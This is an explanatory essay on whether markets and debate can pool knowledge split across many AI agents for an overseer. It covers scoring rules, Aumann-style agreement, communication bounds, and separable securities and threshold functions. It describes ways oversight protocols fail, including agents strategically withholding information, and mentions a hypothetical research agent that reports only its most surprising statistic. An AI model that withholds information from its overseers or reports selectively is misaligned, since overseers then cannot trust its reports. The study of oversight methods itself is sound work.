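# What markets and debates can and cannot aggregate from many AI agents

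## What would it mean to pool what many AI agents know?

Information aggregation means combining what several agents separately know into a single estimate. Economists have studied it mainly in markets, where a price can reflect facts that no single trader knows in full. Markets with human traders have a fairly good record. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) cites comparisons in which the Iowa Electronic Market, a small exchange for bets on US elections, was more accurate than concurrent opinion polls about three times in four. Markets inside Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight.

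AI safety researchers have their own reason to be interested. As AI systems grow more capable, the people responsible for them become less able to check their work directly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that runs for twelve hours in a sealed data centre, does one or two weeks' worth of human research, and sends back something like a scientific paper. The reader sees only the finished paper. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent doing quantitative social science, which might compute hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then write up the most surprising one in a paper where nothing looks wrong.

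Scalable oversight refers to methods by which a weaker judge supervises AI systems whose work it cannot fully check. Some of these methods have AI systems trade or argue with one another, on the assumption that a second capable system can find flaws better than a person can and will point them out if suitably rewarded.

Trading or argument might also help an overseer who has many agents working on one project. Each agent knows things the others do not. For example, one may have read the logs and another the documentation. If the overseer asks every agent for everything it has seen, the answer may be far too long to read. A market instead produces a single number that any agent with relevant knowledge has an incentive to move, and the overseer does not have to decide in advance which agent is expert on what. Whether the overseer can trust that number depends on how the agents' knowledge combines.

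### Signals and pooled information

The theory describes agents who reason with probabilities. A prior is the probability an agent assigns to a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and a posterior belief is the probability it assigns afterwards. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives a medical example. If one person in a thousand has a disease, and a test is ten times as likely to come up positive in people who have it as in people who don't, a positive result raises the probability that a person has the disease from 0.1% to about 1%.

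An agent's signal is the piece of private information it holds. Most of the theorems assume a common prior, meaning that all the agents start with the same probabilities before any of them sees a signal, so any later differences come only from the signals. This is a strong idealisation for people, but copies of one language model that differ only in what they have read may come closer to it.

Pooled information is what someone would know if they saw every agent's signal. It is usually not an average of the agents' opinions. In another of Neyman's examples, a coin lands heads with probability either 1/3 or 2/3, and both are equally likely at the outset. Two experts each see one flip, and both see heads. Each expert's estimate of the coin's chance of heads rises from 1/2 to 5/9. If they saw different flips, the pooled estimate is 3/5, higher than either expert's estimate. If they saw the same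 flip, it stays at 5/9. The experts report the same numbers in both cases, so an overseer who sees only the reports needs to know how the signals are related before she can combine them.

A market or debate has aggregated its agents' information when the final price or verdict equals what the pooled information implies. *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) defines this for a sequence of public forecasts. As trading goes on, the probability that the forecast lies more than any given distance from the value implied by the pooled signals must shrink towards zero. This standard is relative to what the agents know between them, so a market that settles on 3/5 in the coin example has aggregated perfectly, even though the coin's true chance of heads is 1/3 or 2/3.

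### The two-bit example

Suppose agents A and B each hold one bit, a 0 or a 1, set by an independent fair coin toss. The question is whether the bits differ. The answer is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the bits, also called their parity, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1.

| A's bit | B's bit | Do they differ? | A's forecast | B's forecast | Forecast from both bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
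| 0 | 0 | no | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Suppose two agents each see one independent fair bit, and the question is whether the bits match. Neither agent's bit tells it anything about the answer, but together the two bits settle it. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) use this case in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* to show that agents can agree and still be far from accurate. Both agents estimate the probability at 1/2 from the start, while their pooled information would put it at 0 or 1. Signals like these, which are more informative once the other signals are known, are called complements. If ten agents each hold such a bit and the question is the parity of all ten, even nine of them pooling their bits would still be at 1/2.

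This structure can arise in ordinary situations. One agent has read a log in which a flag is set to 1, and another has read the manual that explains whether 1 means "passed" or "failed". If the flag was equally likely to be 0 or 1, and 1 was equally likely to mean either result, each agent still sees a 50% chance that the test passed. *Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan, 2012) gives a political example. A caucus-goer in Iowa knows whether a candidate will win the state, while an analyst in Washington knows only whether the candidate's results in Iowa and the general election will match. Each puts the candidate's chance of becoming president at one half.

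### Paying for forecasts

An overseer needs honest forecasts before she can combine them, and some natural ways of paying forecasters don't encourage honesty. Suppose a forecaster who reports a probability r of rain receives r if it rains and 1 − r if it does not. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects 0.58 from reporting it honestly (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) but 0.7 from reporting 100%, so she will exaggerate.

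A proper scoring rule is a payment whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports her true belief. The best-known is the quadratic rule, which penalises a forecast by its squared error, (x − r)², where r is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports r expects a penalty of (r − p)² + p(1 − p). She cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when r equals p, so she minimises her expected penalty by reporting p.

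A scoring rule deals with one forecaster at a time. Hanson's market scoring rule extends it to a group by letting everyone share a single public forecast, which anyone may revise. Whoever revises it is paid, once the outcome is known, the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one:

payoff = s(new forecast) − s(old forecast)

Suppose an agent moves a forecast from 0.5 to 0.8 under the quadratic rule. If the event happens, the old forecast scores −0.25 and the new one −0.04, so the agent gains 0.21. If the event does not happen, the scores are −0.25 and −0.64, so the agent loses 0.39. An agent that believes the probability is 0.8 therefore expects to gain 0.8 × 0.21 − 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.09, which is the square of the distance it moved the forecast. An agent with nothing to add can leave the forecast unchanged and get zero.

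The sponsor's total payment stays small however many agents take part, because each agent who revises the forecast in effect pays the previous one. In total, the sponsor pays only the last forecast's score minus the first's, which is at most 0.25 for a yes-or-no question that opens at 0.5. The scheme is equivalent to an ordinary market with an automatic dealer that sells a security (here a contract that pays $1 if the event happens) at a price that rises as agents buy. In this setting, the price and the forecast are the same number.

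The argument for honesty covers a single revision, so it holds for a myopic agent, one that maximises only the reward of its current step. An agent that looks ahead to later trades might do better by withholding some of its information.

If such a market opens at 0.5 on the two-bit question, an agent that knew both bits could earn a sure 0.25 by moving the forecast to 1 if the bits differ or to 0 if they match. But each agent knows only one bit, so it believes the probability is 1/2. Moving the forecast to 0.8, for example, would give it an expected payoff of −0.09. Both agents therefore leave the forecast at 0.5, which is the right choice given what each knows.

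### Debate and market making

A market scoring rule needs a known outcome to score predictions against. Hanson assumes that someone can eventually verify the answer with little controversy, which is reasonable for elections and rainfall. But people may never be able to verify in this way whether a research agent's statistical assumptions were sound. The two oversight methods discussed here use a judge's opinion instead of an outcome.

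*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one side can win, so each has an incentive to expose the weak points in its opponent's case. Ideally, this narrows the dispute to a claim simple enough for the judge to assess.

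*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes a training method, called market making, that uses two models. One predicts what the judge will believe at the end of the process, and the other is rewarded for producing arguments that move the judge away from that prediction. Training continues until the prediction stops changing, and then the developers keep the predictor and discard the arguer.

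### Split knowledge and uncheckable knowledge

A judge may be unable to get an answer that the agents could supply, either because their knowledge is split among them or because the judge cannot check it. In the two-bit problem, no agent has the answer, but the judge could quickly work it out from both bits. In a second case, both agents have gone through a ten-thousand-line proof and found an error. Pooling their signals would add nothing, because each agent already knows everything the other knows. The judge still cannot check their finding, because the judge cannot follow the proof.

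The theory of markets is about knowledge split among agents, and it assumes they have unlimited computation. An ideal reasoner who has a proof already knows whether it is valid, so the theory cannot describe a judge who has all the evidence but cannot see what follows from it. Most of the theory of debate assumes a judge with little computing power and two opponents with far more, who could both work out the answer, and studies what the judge can learn from them. Experiments often have a similar setup. For instance, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) had human and AI judges follow debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries that take domain expertise to assess. A good result in such an experiment is evidence that debate can convey expertise to someone who lacks it, but much weaker evidence that debate can assemble an answer that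 neither debater has.

Real cases may well mix the two. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that work on scalable oversight has treated the AI's advantage as largely computational, when it more likely comes from facts about the world that the AI has learned and people have not. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It probably succeeds because it has learned regularities in the proteins that nature produces, not because it can solve the hardest problems of that form by brute calculation. If they are right, split knowledge deserves more attention than the debate literature has given it, since agents trained on different data, or sent to read different files, will have learned different facts.

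### Three ways to fail

Knowledge split among agents can stay split even when a judge could check everything. Small changes to the two-bit example show three of several reasons why.

The messages a protocol allows may not be able to convey what the agents know. If the bits are fair and the agents can exchange only forecasts, A submits 1/2 whichever bit it holds, so B can learn nothing from A's forecast, however well B reasons. Chen and colleagues point out that a second contract would fix this problem in their election example. The caucus-goer would trade in a market on the Iowa result, and the analyst would learn enough from watching that price move to trade correctly on the presidency.

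Agents may also have no reason to reveal what they know. Suppose A and B can post messages alongside their trades. If A announces its bit, B can work out the answer, move the forecast all the way to it and collect the whole 0.25, while A gets nothing. So each agent would rather wait for the other to speak first.

Finally, agents may fail to infer what others know, even when the others' actions reveal it. If B's bit is 1 with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5, an honest A forecasts 0.51 when its own bit is 0 and 0.49 when it is 1. The forecast fully reveals A's bit, but only if B works out why it moved by 0.01. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) had teams of three language models trade under a market scoring rule. The contracts were of a type, called separable, for which rational traders in theory always aggregate their information. In the hardest of the four set-ups,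 which required several layers of reasoning about what the others must have seen, the median market priced the correct answer at 0.5. Stronger models tested three months later aggregated information no more often in that set-up.

These failures need very different remedies. More capable agents still can't pool what they know if their messages carry too little information, and allowing richer messages won't make an agent share what it prefers to withhold. An overseer also can't tell from the price which remedy is needed. When a market closes at 1/2, the agents may have failed to pool what they knew, or they may have had nothing to pool.

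## Why do rational agents converge, and on what?

Agents who share a prior and see the same evidence should hold the same beliefs. More surprisingly, agents who share a prior but see different evidence will end up with the same beliefs even if they exchange only their estimates. Economists proved versions of this from 1976 onwards, and computer scientists later worked out how long it takes. These theorems concern agreement, meaning that the agents' estimates are close to each other. Accuracy also requires the estimates to be close to what the pooled information implies.

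### Common knowledge

Aumann (1976) proved the original result in *Agreeing to Disagree*. In his model, an agent's signal divides the possible states of the world into cells. The agent knows which cell contains the true state, but not which state within that cell is the true one. In the two-bit example, the four states fall into two cells for A, one for each value of its bit.

A fact is common knowledge between two agents if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. Aumann proved that if two agents have a common prior, and their posterior beliefs about an event are common knowledge, then those beliefs are equal.

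To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that A puts the probability of the event at 0.7 and B puts it at q. Take the smallest set of states that the agents commonly know to contain the true one. This set consists of whole cells of A's partition, and the event has probability 0.7 in each of them. The event's probability in the set is a weighted average of its probabilities in the cells, so it is 0.7. The set also consists of whole cells of B's partition, and the event has probability q in each of those. By the same averaging, its probability in the set is q, so q must be 0.7.

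Two agents can know each other's estimates and still disagree. In Aumann's counterexample there are four equally likely states, and the event happens in states 1 and 4. A can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and B can tell only whether it is state 4. If the true state is 1, A estimates the event's probability at 1/2 and B at 1/3, and each can work out the other's estimate. They can still disagree because B cannot rule out state 3, where A would not know whether B's estimate was 1/3 or 1.

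### Taking turns

Suppose these two agents now announce their estimates in turn. A says 1/2 and B says 1/3, and neither learns anything about the event. Then A says 1/2 again, and B can rule out state 3, because in that state A would have realised from B's answer that the state was not 4 and would have dropped to 0. B therefore moves to 1/2.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that repeatedly announcing estimates always leads to agreement when each agent has finitely many cells. Each announcement either splits some of the listener's cells or leaves them all unchanged. Only finitely many splits are possible, so the announcements eventually reach a point where no one learns anything new (Hanson 2002). The estimates are then common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

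The exchange can look stuck for a long time before it ends. For any number n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis could construct a case in which both agents repeat the same conflicting estimates for n − 1 steps and then agree at the next. Agents can also agree for several turns and then change their estimates. *Rational Dialogues* (2023), by the same two economists, gives an example in which two agents say 1/4 in turn, twice each, and then both say 3/4. The first 1/4 reveals nothing, but from each later one the listener learns that the speaker is not in a state where it would have been certain. Someone who saw only the first four turns could not have told that the agents were still learning.

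The final estimate may also differ from the one the agents would have reached by sharing their signals. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on LessWrong, an online forum, gives an example. A coin lands on one side 90% of the time, and heads and tails are equally likely to be the favoured side. Someone flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one flip, chosen independently at random, and each knows which flip they saw but not which one the other saw. Both see heads, so both are 90% confident that the coin favours heads. When Abigail announces this, Benjamin infers that she saw heads too, possibly on the other flip, and moves to 94%. Abigail then does the same, and neither changes their estimate again. If they had said which flips they saw, they would have ended at 99% if the flips were different and 90% if they were the same.

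The information they failed to pool here has the same form as the two-bit question. Which flip each person saw is a fair bit, and all that matters is whether the two bits match. So a question on which the agents otherwise make good progress can contain a parity problem.

### How many messages agreement takes

Agreement that is guaranteed in finitely many steps could still take far too many. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) gives a limit for two agents with a common prior who take turns announcing their estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1. They need at most 1/(δε²) messages for their estimates to be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. Getting within 0.1 of each other 90% of the time therefore takes at most 1,000 messages, however much each agent knows. In *The Communication Cost of Agreement* (2004), the text of a talk, Aaronson recalls conjecturing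 the opposite, that even approximate agreement would sometimes require agents to exchange nearly everything they knew.

The proof starts from the fact that a rational agent cannot predict which way new evidence will move its estimate. If it could, it would already have changed the estimate. For the same reason, it cannot predict which way another agent's next estimate will differ from its own. Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that she puts it at 90%. Given a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, since he will now take into account whatever led her to that number.

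Let a be the estimate that A has just announced, and b the estimate that B holds after hearing it. Because b averages out to a, the mean squares of the two estimates (written E[·]) satisfy

E[b²] = E[a²] + E[(b − a)²]

If the agents still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the last term is more than δε². So every message sent before they agree raises the mean square by more than δε². The mean square of a number between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

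An estimate with many decimal places could carry a lot of information, so Aaronson also analysed a version with very short messages. It uses an imaginary observer, Charlie, who hears everything the agents say but has no signal of his own. Each agent says "high" if its estimate is more than ε/4 above Charlie's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise. The number of messages still grows only as 1/(δε²), though the proof has a constant factor of 3,072, which Aaronson did not try to reduce.

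Agents can agree with much less communication than they need to find the right answer, because they can agree before they have learned it. If each agent holds n bits, they have to exchange on the order of n bits to approximate a randomly chosen function of all their bits to within 0.1.

One of Aaronson's own constructions makes the difference large. A holds a string of fair bits x₁, x₂, … and B holds y₁, y₂, …. Each bit is +1 or −1, so the product of two bits shows whether they match. The agents want to estimate

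1/2 + 2ε(x₁ + x₁y₁ + y₁x₂ + x₂y₂ + …)

with any value below 0 or above 1 moved back to the nearer limit. At first only x₁ is any use, because every other bit appears only in products with bits that its holder doesn't know. A's first estimate reveals x₁, which makes y₁ useful to B. B's reply reveals y₁, which makes x₂ useful to A, and so on. Every message settles one disagreement and creates another of the same size.

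If ε is 0.001 and δ is 1/2, Aaronson's formula gives each agent about 960 bits, and the agents have to work through the whole chain before they agree. Aaronson also found a much faster protocol for this case, in which each agent sends a single message with 11 of its bits. Each bit has more random noise added than the one before, so that the exchange tapers off instead of stopping at a point where one agent knows more than the other. At least half the time, the agents' estimates are then within 0.001 of each other. But neither agent knows anything about the other's remaining bits, and their estimates are typically about 0.09 away from the pooled answer, which the slow protocol would have found.

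### Fair bits and slightly biased bits

In the two-bit question, each agent says 1/2 whichever bit it holds. Their estimates are therefore common knowledge before either has spoken, and more rounds won't change them. In Aaronson's three-word version, both agents say "medium" forever. But if A stated its bit outright, B would know the answer, and B's next estimate would reveal it to everyone else.

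Now suppose each bit is 1 with probability 0.51. The probability that the bits differ is 2 × 0.51 × 0.49 = 0.4998, so a market on the question opens at that price. As before, A's forecast of 0.51 or 0.49 reveals its bit, and B can then move the price to the answer.

| A's bit | B's bit | Opening price | After A trades | After B trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4998 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4998 | 0.51 | 1 |
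| 1 | 0 | 0.4998 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4998 | 0.49 | 0 |

A's trade is useful to B only as a clue to what A saw. When both bits are 0, A raises the price slightly, even though the correct price is 0. If B treated A's forecast as an opinion and averaged it with its own, B would learn nothing of value.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that if a prior is picked at random, two agents reach the pooled estimate in one step with probability 1, so complete failures like the one with fair bits are rare. Information stays hidden only if two different signals lead to exactly the same estimate, and a random prior almost never produces such a tie. The LessWrong review illustrates this with two people who each roll a die and want to know whether the numbers match. With fair dice, both say 1/6 whatever they rolled. If the six faces have slightly different chances, ranging from 16.4% to 17.0%, each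 person's estimate reveals their roll.

But the differences that reveal an agent's information can be tiny, and several ordinary imperfections can hide them. In the market above, A moves the price by only 0.01. If traders round their forecasts to the nearest tenth, A's forecast is 0.5 whichever bit it holds. Rounding to whole percentages would be precise enough here, but not if the bits were 1 with probability 0.501. Random error can also hide the difference. If A's forecast has an error with a standard deviation of 0.05, B can guess A's bit correctly only about 58% of the time, and would need around 135 independent readings to be right 99% of the time. A itself may not know its estimate precisely enough. An agent that estimates probabilities by simulating cases would need about 13,500 of them to tell 0.51 from 0.49 with 99% reliability.

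A stopping rule can hide the difference too. The agents' estimates start at most 0.02 apart, so a protocol with a tolerance of 0.05 would count them as agreeing before anyone had spoken. In the three-word version with that tolerance, both agents would say "medium", because their estimates differ from Charlie's by about 0.01, which is below the threshold of 0.0125.

Aaronson's bound guarantees only that the agents will agree at some step, and he notes that agents can nearly agree for a long time and then disagree violently. That happens here if A states its estimate exactly. B jumps to 0 or 1 while A is still near 1/2, so the gap grows to about 1/2 before both agents settle on the right answer. An overseer who stopped the exchange once the estimates were close would have ended it just before they moved toward that answer.

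Only a very special prior makes the exchange fail exactly, but many nearby priors make it fail in practice. Exact ties may not be unusual either, since an agent that has no idea whether a flag of 1 means "passed" or "failed" will probably give each meaning a probability of exactly 50%.

### Parity among many agents

The convergence results extend to larger groups. Aaronson considered N agents who pass estimates along a network in which every agent can reach every other, directly or through intermediaries. On the order of Nd²/(δε²) messages are enough for every pair to agree, where d is the number of links between the two agents furthest apart.

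Suppose k agents each hold one fair random bit and are asked for the parity of all k bits. They agree before exchanging any messages, because each assigns probability 1/2 to either answer. Even k − 1 agents who pooled their bits would still assign 1/2. If the agents stated their bits directly, k − 1 one-bit messages would be enough for the last agent to work out the answer.

A small bias does much less to help a large group. Suppose each bit is 1 with probability 1/2 + b. An agent that knows all but m of the bits will have an estimate that differs from 1/2 by

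(2b)^m / 2

With b = 0.01, this is 0.01 when one bit is missing and 0.0002 when two are. The first of ten agents to speak is missing nine bits, so its estimate differs from 1/2 by about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁶, close to the smallest difference that can be represented in a standard 64-bit number. Even if every agent could read such differences, the price would stay within 0.0002 of 1/2 through the first eight trades. The ninth trade would move it about 0.01 away from 1/2, and the tenth would move it to 0 or 1.

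The first of the ten agents could move the price by a full percentage point only if each bit were 1 with probability of about 0.82 or more, or 0.18 or less. The exchange fails between two agents only when the bits are close to fair, but among ten it can fail even when they are far from fair. The case for treating such failures as rare therefore weakens as the group grows.

### Many agents and many objectives

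All of these results rely on a common prior. Aumann acknowledged that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree anyway, which might be evidence against the assumption. Aaronson defends it by arguing that if two people's priors differ, something must have caused the difference, and before that they had the same prior. He may be right, but this doesn't help an overseer whose agents may have different priors now.

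In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) drops the common-prior assumption. N agents, some human and some AI, have to agree about M objectives, each of which gives a score between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states. The agents can start with different priors, and ν measures how far apart these are, with ν = 0 meaning that they share a common prior. With high probability, every pair of agents has to end up within ε of each other on the expected score for every objective. Nayebi assumes that the agents are honest and rational, and that they know how one another's information divides up the states.

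Nayebi proves that for some objectives and priors, any protocol needs at least on the order of

MN² log(1/ε)

bits. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. The growth with M is what one would expect if each objective needs a conversation of its own. It becomes a serious obstacle when there are exponentially many objectives, and Nayebi concludes that people should agree on a short list of values for AI systems instead of trying to specify all of them.

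The cost of doing without a common prior shows up more clearly in the upper bound. Nayebi's agents exchange estimates until their beliefs are consistent with some common prior, and then follow Aaronson's protocol. This takes at most on the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

messages. Aaronson's bound did not depend on the number of states at all, but this one grows in proportion to it, and thirty yes-or-no facts already give about a billion states. For one class of protocols, in which each bit of a message can change its likelihood by only a limited factor, Nayebi proves that a cost proportional to Dν is unavoidable in the worst case. It disappears when ν is 0. Copies of one language model might therefore find it much cheaper to agree with each other than with the people overseeing them.

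Nayebi also considers agents with limited computing power. For two agents with a common prior and very loose tolerances of 1/2, the upper bound on one protocol's computing steps is far greater than the number of atoms in the universe, though agreement may need fewer steps. A separate lower bound shows that sampling-based protocols of this kind can need exponentially many samples when the agents' priors differ over a rare state.

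Nayebi argues that if agreement is hard for ideal agents, it can only be harder for real ones. That is true only if the real agents seriously try to use their evidence. Aaronson points out that two agents who ignore everything they know and both say 1/3 will agree immediately.

A larger limitation is that the framework compares the agents' estimates only with each other. Agents who hold fair parity bits satisfy its criterion without sending a message, however many objectives there are. Agreement is evidence of accuracy only if the signals meet some further condition, such as the one that Frongillo and colleagues propose for substitutes. Nayebi's *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), an earlier version of the work, presents AI safety via debate as the special case in which two agents must agree exactly, and this requirement replaces the outside judge. Two debaters who each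 hold one fair bit and both answer 1/2 already meet it.

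## Which questions does trading always price correctly?

The market on two fair bits stays at 1/2 because the answer is still uncertain and neither trader's signal changes that trader's estimate. Ostrovsky used these two conditions to define a general class of securities, and proved that they are exactly the ones self-interested traders are certain to price correctly in the end.

### Separable securities

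A security X pays an amount X(ω) in each state ω of the world. The traders' signals together identify the true state. (If the outcome would still be uncertain after pooling, X(ω) can stand for the expected payoff given every signal.)

For a given division of information among the traders, X is non-separable if there are a prior P and a number v such that

- P gives positive probability to at least one state in which X pays something other than v, and
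- in every state with positive probability under P, every trader's expectation of X, given its signal, is v.

If no such P and v exist, X is separable. The XOR of two bits is non-separable, because fair independent bits and v = 1/2 meet both conditions. P doesn't have to be the traders' actual prior, and it may assign zero probability to some states.

In Ostrovsky's model, traders with a common prior take turns revising a forecast under a market scoring rule, with no limit on the number of turns. Each trader maximises its total payoff over all its turns. The traders are in equilibrium if none of them could gain by switching to a different strategy while the others kept theirs. Ostrovsky proved two things:

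- If X is separable, then for every prior and in every equilibrium, the forecast converges to the value that the pooled information implies.
- If X is non-separable, then for some prior there is an equilibrium in which it does not.

The guarantee for separable securities holds for any opening price and any strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one under which a trader's expected score is highest only when they report their true belief. It also holds in a more conventional market, where informed traders' orders mix with random orders from uninformed traders. Traders who look ahead may withhold information for a while, but they can't keep the price of a separable security wrong forever.

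### Why doubt cannot last

The proof uses an imaginary observer who, like Aaronson's Charlie, hears everything but has no signal. This observer also knows the traders' strategies. As in Aaronson's proof, he cannot predict which way the next forecast will move his own beliefs. Because his beliefs change unpredictably but stay between 0 and 1, they must approach a limit, by a standard result called the martingale convergence theorem.

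Suppose that in the limit the observer still doesn't know what the security pays. Because the security is separable, at least one trader must have an expectation e that varies with its signal. Under the quadratic rule, that trader expects to gain (e − z)² by moving the price from its current value z to e. Averaged over the trader's possible signals, this gain is at least the variance of e, wherever the other traders have left the price.

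For example, suppose a security pays 1 if two fair bits are both 1. A trader who sees one of the bits expects a payoff of 1/2 if that bit is 1, and 0 otherwise. The variance of this expectation is 1/16, so before anyone has revealed anything, the trader can expect to make at least 1/16 from a single trade.

Since the observer's beliefs have settled, about the same profit is available at each of this trader's later turns. But the total that traders can win from the sponsor is limited, so late in the market each trader expects almost nothing from continuing with its strategy. This trader would do better to move the price to e once and never trade again, so its strategy was not an equilibrium strategy, which contradicts the starting assumption.

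The other possibility is that the observer becomes certain of the payoff but the price stays different from it. The observer must be right, because beliefs formed this way are correct on average. Any trader could then profit by moving the price to the payoff, so this cannot be an equilibrium either.

The argument works only if some trader has useful information whatever beliefs the observer ends up with. The definition of separability therefore covers every prior, not only the one the traders start with.

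The result for non-separable securities is much easier to prove. If the traders have the prior P from the definition and all forecast v at every turn, nobody learns anything from the forecasts. Everyone's expectation of the security's value therefore stays at v, and nobody can expect to gain by moving the price.

### What the theorem leaves open

A market on a non-separable security isn't guaranteed to aggregate traders' information, but it may still do so, as it did for the XOR of two slightly biased bits. Ostrovsky notes that for a generic prior (all but a negligible set of exceptions), such a market aggregates information in every equilibrium where traders don't randomise. As with honest forecasters, a generic prior rules out the exact ties that hide information, though the differences may still be too small for anyone to notice. He left open whether the result holds in equilibria where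 traders do randomise.

The guarantee for separable securities applies only in the limit of an endless sequence of trades and gives no rate of convergence. Ostrovsky also considered conventional markets with a fixed number of trading periods. For markets with several strategic traders, he proved that the final price approaches the pooled value as the number of periods grows, but only by excluding equilibria in which one trader's activity keeps prices much further from the right value than they would be if that trader stopped. He did not know whether such equilibria exist.

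The theorem also does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists. Ostrovsky proved that one exists for a version of the conventional market in which orders come in fixed units. He left the question open for the market scoring rule without discounting of later payoffs.

### A test by sums

Checking every possible prior would be impractical, but Ostrovsky adapted an equivalent test from earlier work on when prices in financial markets reveal everything that traders know. DeMarzo and Skiadas (1998), in *Aggregation, Determinacy, and Informational Efficiency for a Class of Economies*, found that prices need not be fully informative even under some traditional assumptions of finance. DeMarzo and Skiadas (1999) gave necessary and sufficient conditions for equilibria in which prices reveal only part of the information.

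For each value of v, the test assigns a number λ to each signal that each trader might receive. One can think of these numbers as votes on whether the security is worth more or less than v. The security is separable if and only if, for every v, there are votes such that

(X(ω) − v) × (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ) > 0

in every state where X(ω) differs from v. Each λᵢ can depend only on trader i's own signal. The votes must therefore add up to a positive number whenever the security pays more than v, and to a negative number whenever it pays less.

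A security that passes must be separable. To see why, suppose one passed but all the traders were stuck at some value v under some prior P. Given any one signal, the expected value of X − v is zero, and it is still zero after multiplying by that signal's vote. Adding up over all signals and traders, we find that the left-hand side above has expected value zero. But the left-hand side is positive in every state where X differs from v, and P gives at least one such state positive probability. So its expected value must be positive, which is a contradiction.

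For a yes-or-no question, where the security pays 1 or 0, only values of v between 0 and 1 need checking. Suppose each of three traders holds one bit. Three common questions pass easily:

| Question | Vote if the bit is 1 | Vote if the bit is 0 | Sum when the answer is yes | Sum when the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are all three 1? (AND) | +1 | −3 | 3 | −1 or less |
| Is at least one 1? (OR) | +3 | −1 | 1 or more | −3 |
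| Are at least two 1? (majority) | +1 | −1 | 1 or 3 | −1 or −3 |

No sum of votes can compute the XOR of two bits, one held by A and the other by B. Let a₀ and a₁ be A's votes when its bit is 0 or 1, and let b₀ and b₁ be B's. The answer is yes when the bits differ, so a₀ + b₁ and a₁ + b₀ must both be positive. The answer is no when the bits match, so a₀ + b₀ and a₁ + b₁ must both be negative. But both pairs add up to the same total, a₀ + a₁ + b₀ + b₁, which cannot be both positive and negative.

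Ostrovsky uses the test to show that two classes of securities are separable. The first contains securities whose payoff equals the traders' lowest, highest or median signal, or the signal at any other fixed rank. It includes Arrow–Debreu securities, which pay 1 in a single state and 0 in all others. The second contains securities whose payoff rises with the sum of one number from each trader.

Many ordinary cases of pooling evidence belong to the class built on sums. Suppose each trader has one piece of evidence, and the pieces are independent once the answer is fixed, as with separate flips of a coin whose bias is unknown. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the pooled odds is the logarithm of the prior odds plus one term for each trader. The pooled probability rises with that sum, so a market on the question is certain to reach that probability. In the two-bit problem, the bits are not independent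 once the answer is fixed, because if they differ, A's bit determines B's.

### Weighted thresholds

Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues found the same boundary in a simpler setting in *Computation in a Distributed Information Market* (2005), seven years before Ostrovsky's paper. They gave each of n traders one bit and studied which yes-or-no functions of the bits a market could compute. In each round, every trader offers one unit of the security and bids the payoff it honestly expects. The price is the average of the bids, and every trader updates on it before the next round.

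They proved that the price reaches the right answer for every prior if and only if the function is a weighted threshold function. This means that the answer is yes exactly when a weighted sum of the bits,

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

reaches some fixed threshold. With one bit per trader, this is the same as the test by sums. The weight of a trader's bit is the difference between its vote for a 1 and its vote for a 0. What Ostrovsky added was to allow any kind of signal, and to let traders be strategic where Feigenbaum and colleagues had assumed that they bid honestly.

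The proof that other functions can fail also gives a way to construct a prior under which the market fails. Each combination of bits can be represented as a corner of a square, a cube or its higher-dimensional equivalent. A function is a weighted threshold function if a flat surface can separate the corners where the answer is yes from those where it is no. If no flat surface can, then some weighted average of the yes corners equals some weighted average of the no corners. The prior divides half the probability among the yes corners and half among the no corners, using the weights from those averages. Each bit is then equally likely to be 1 whether the answer is yes or no, so every trader bids 1/2 whatever its bit. For the XOR of two bits, both averages are at the centre of the square, and the construction gives two fair, independent bits.

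Of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of two bits, 14 are weighted threshold functions. The exceptions are XOR, which is true when the bits differ, and its opposite, which is true when they match. The share falls quickly as bits are added, to 104 of 256 functions for three bits and 1,882 of 65,536, or about 3%, for four. But many questions an overseer might ask are threshold functions. If each agent has checked one component of a system, "Did anyone find a fault?" is an OR, and "Did at least three checks fail?" is a threshold on a count. "Do these two components use the same convention?" depends on whether two signals match, so trading isn't guaranteed to price it correctly.

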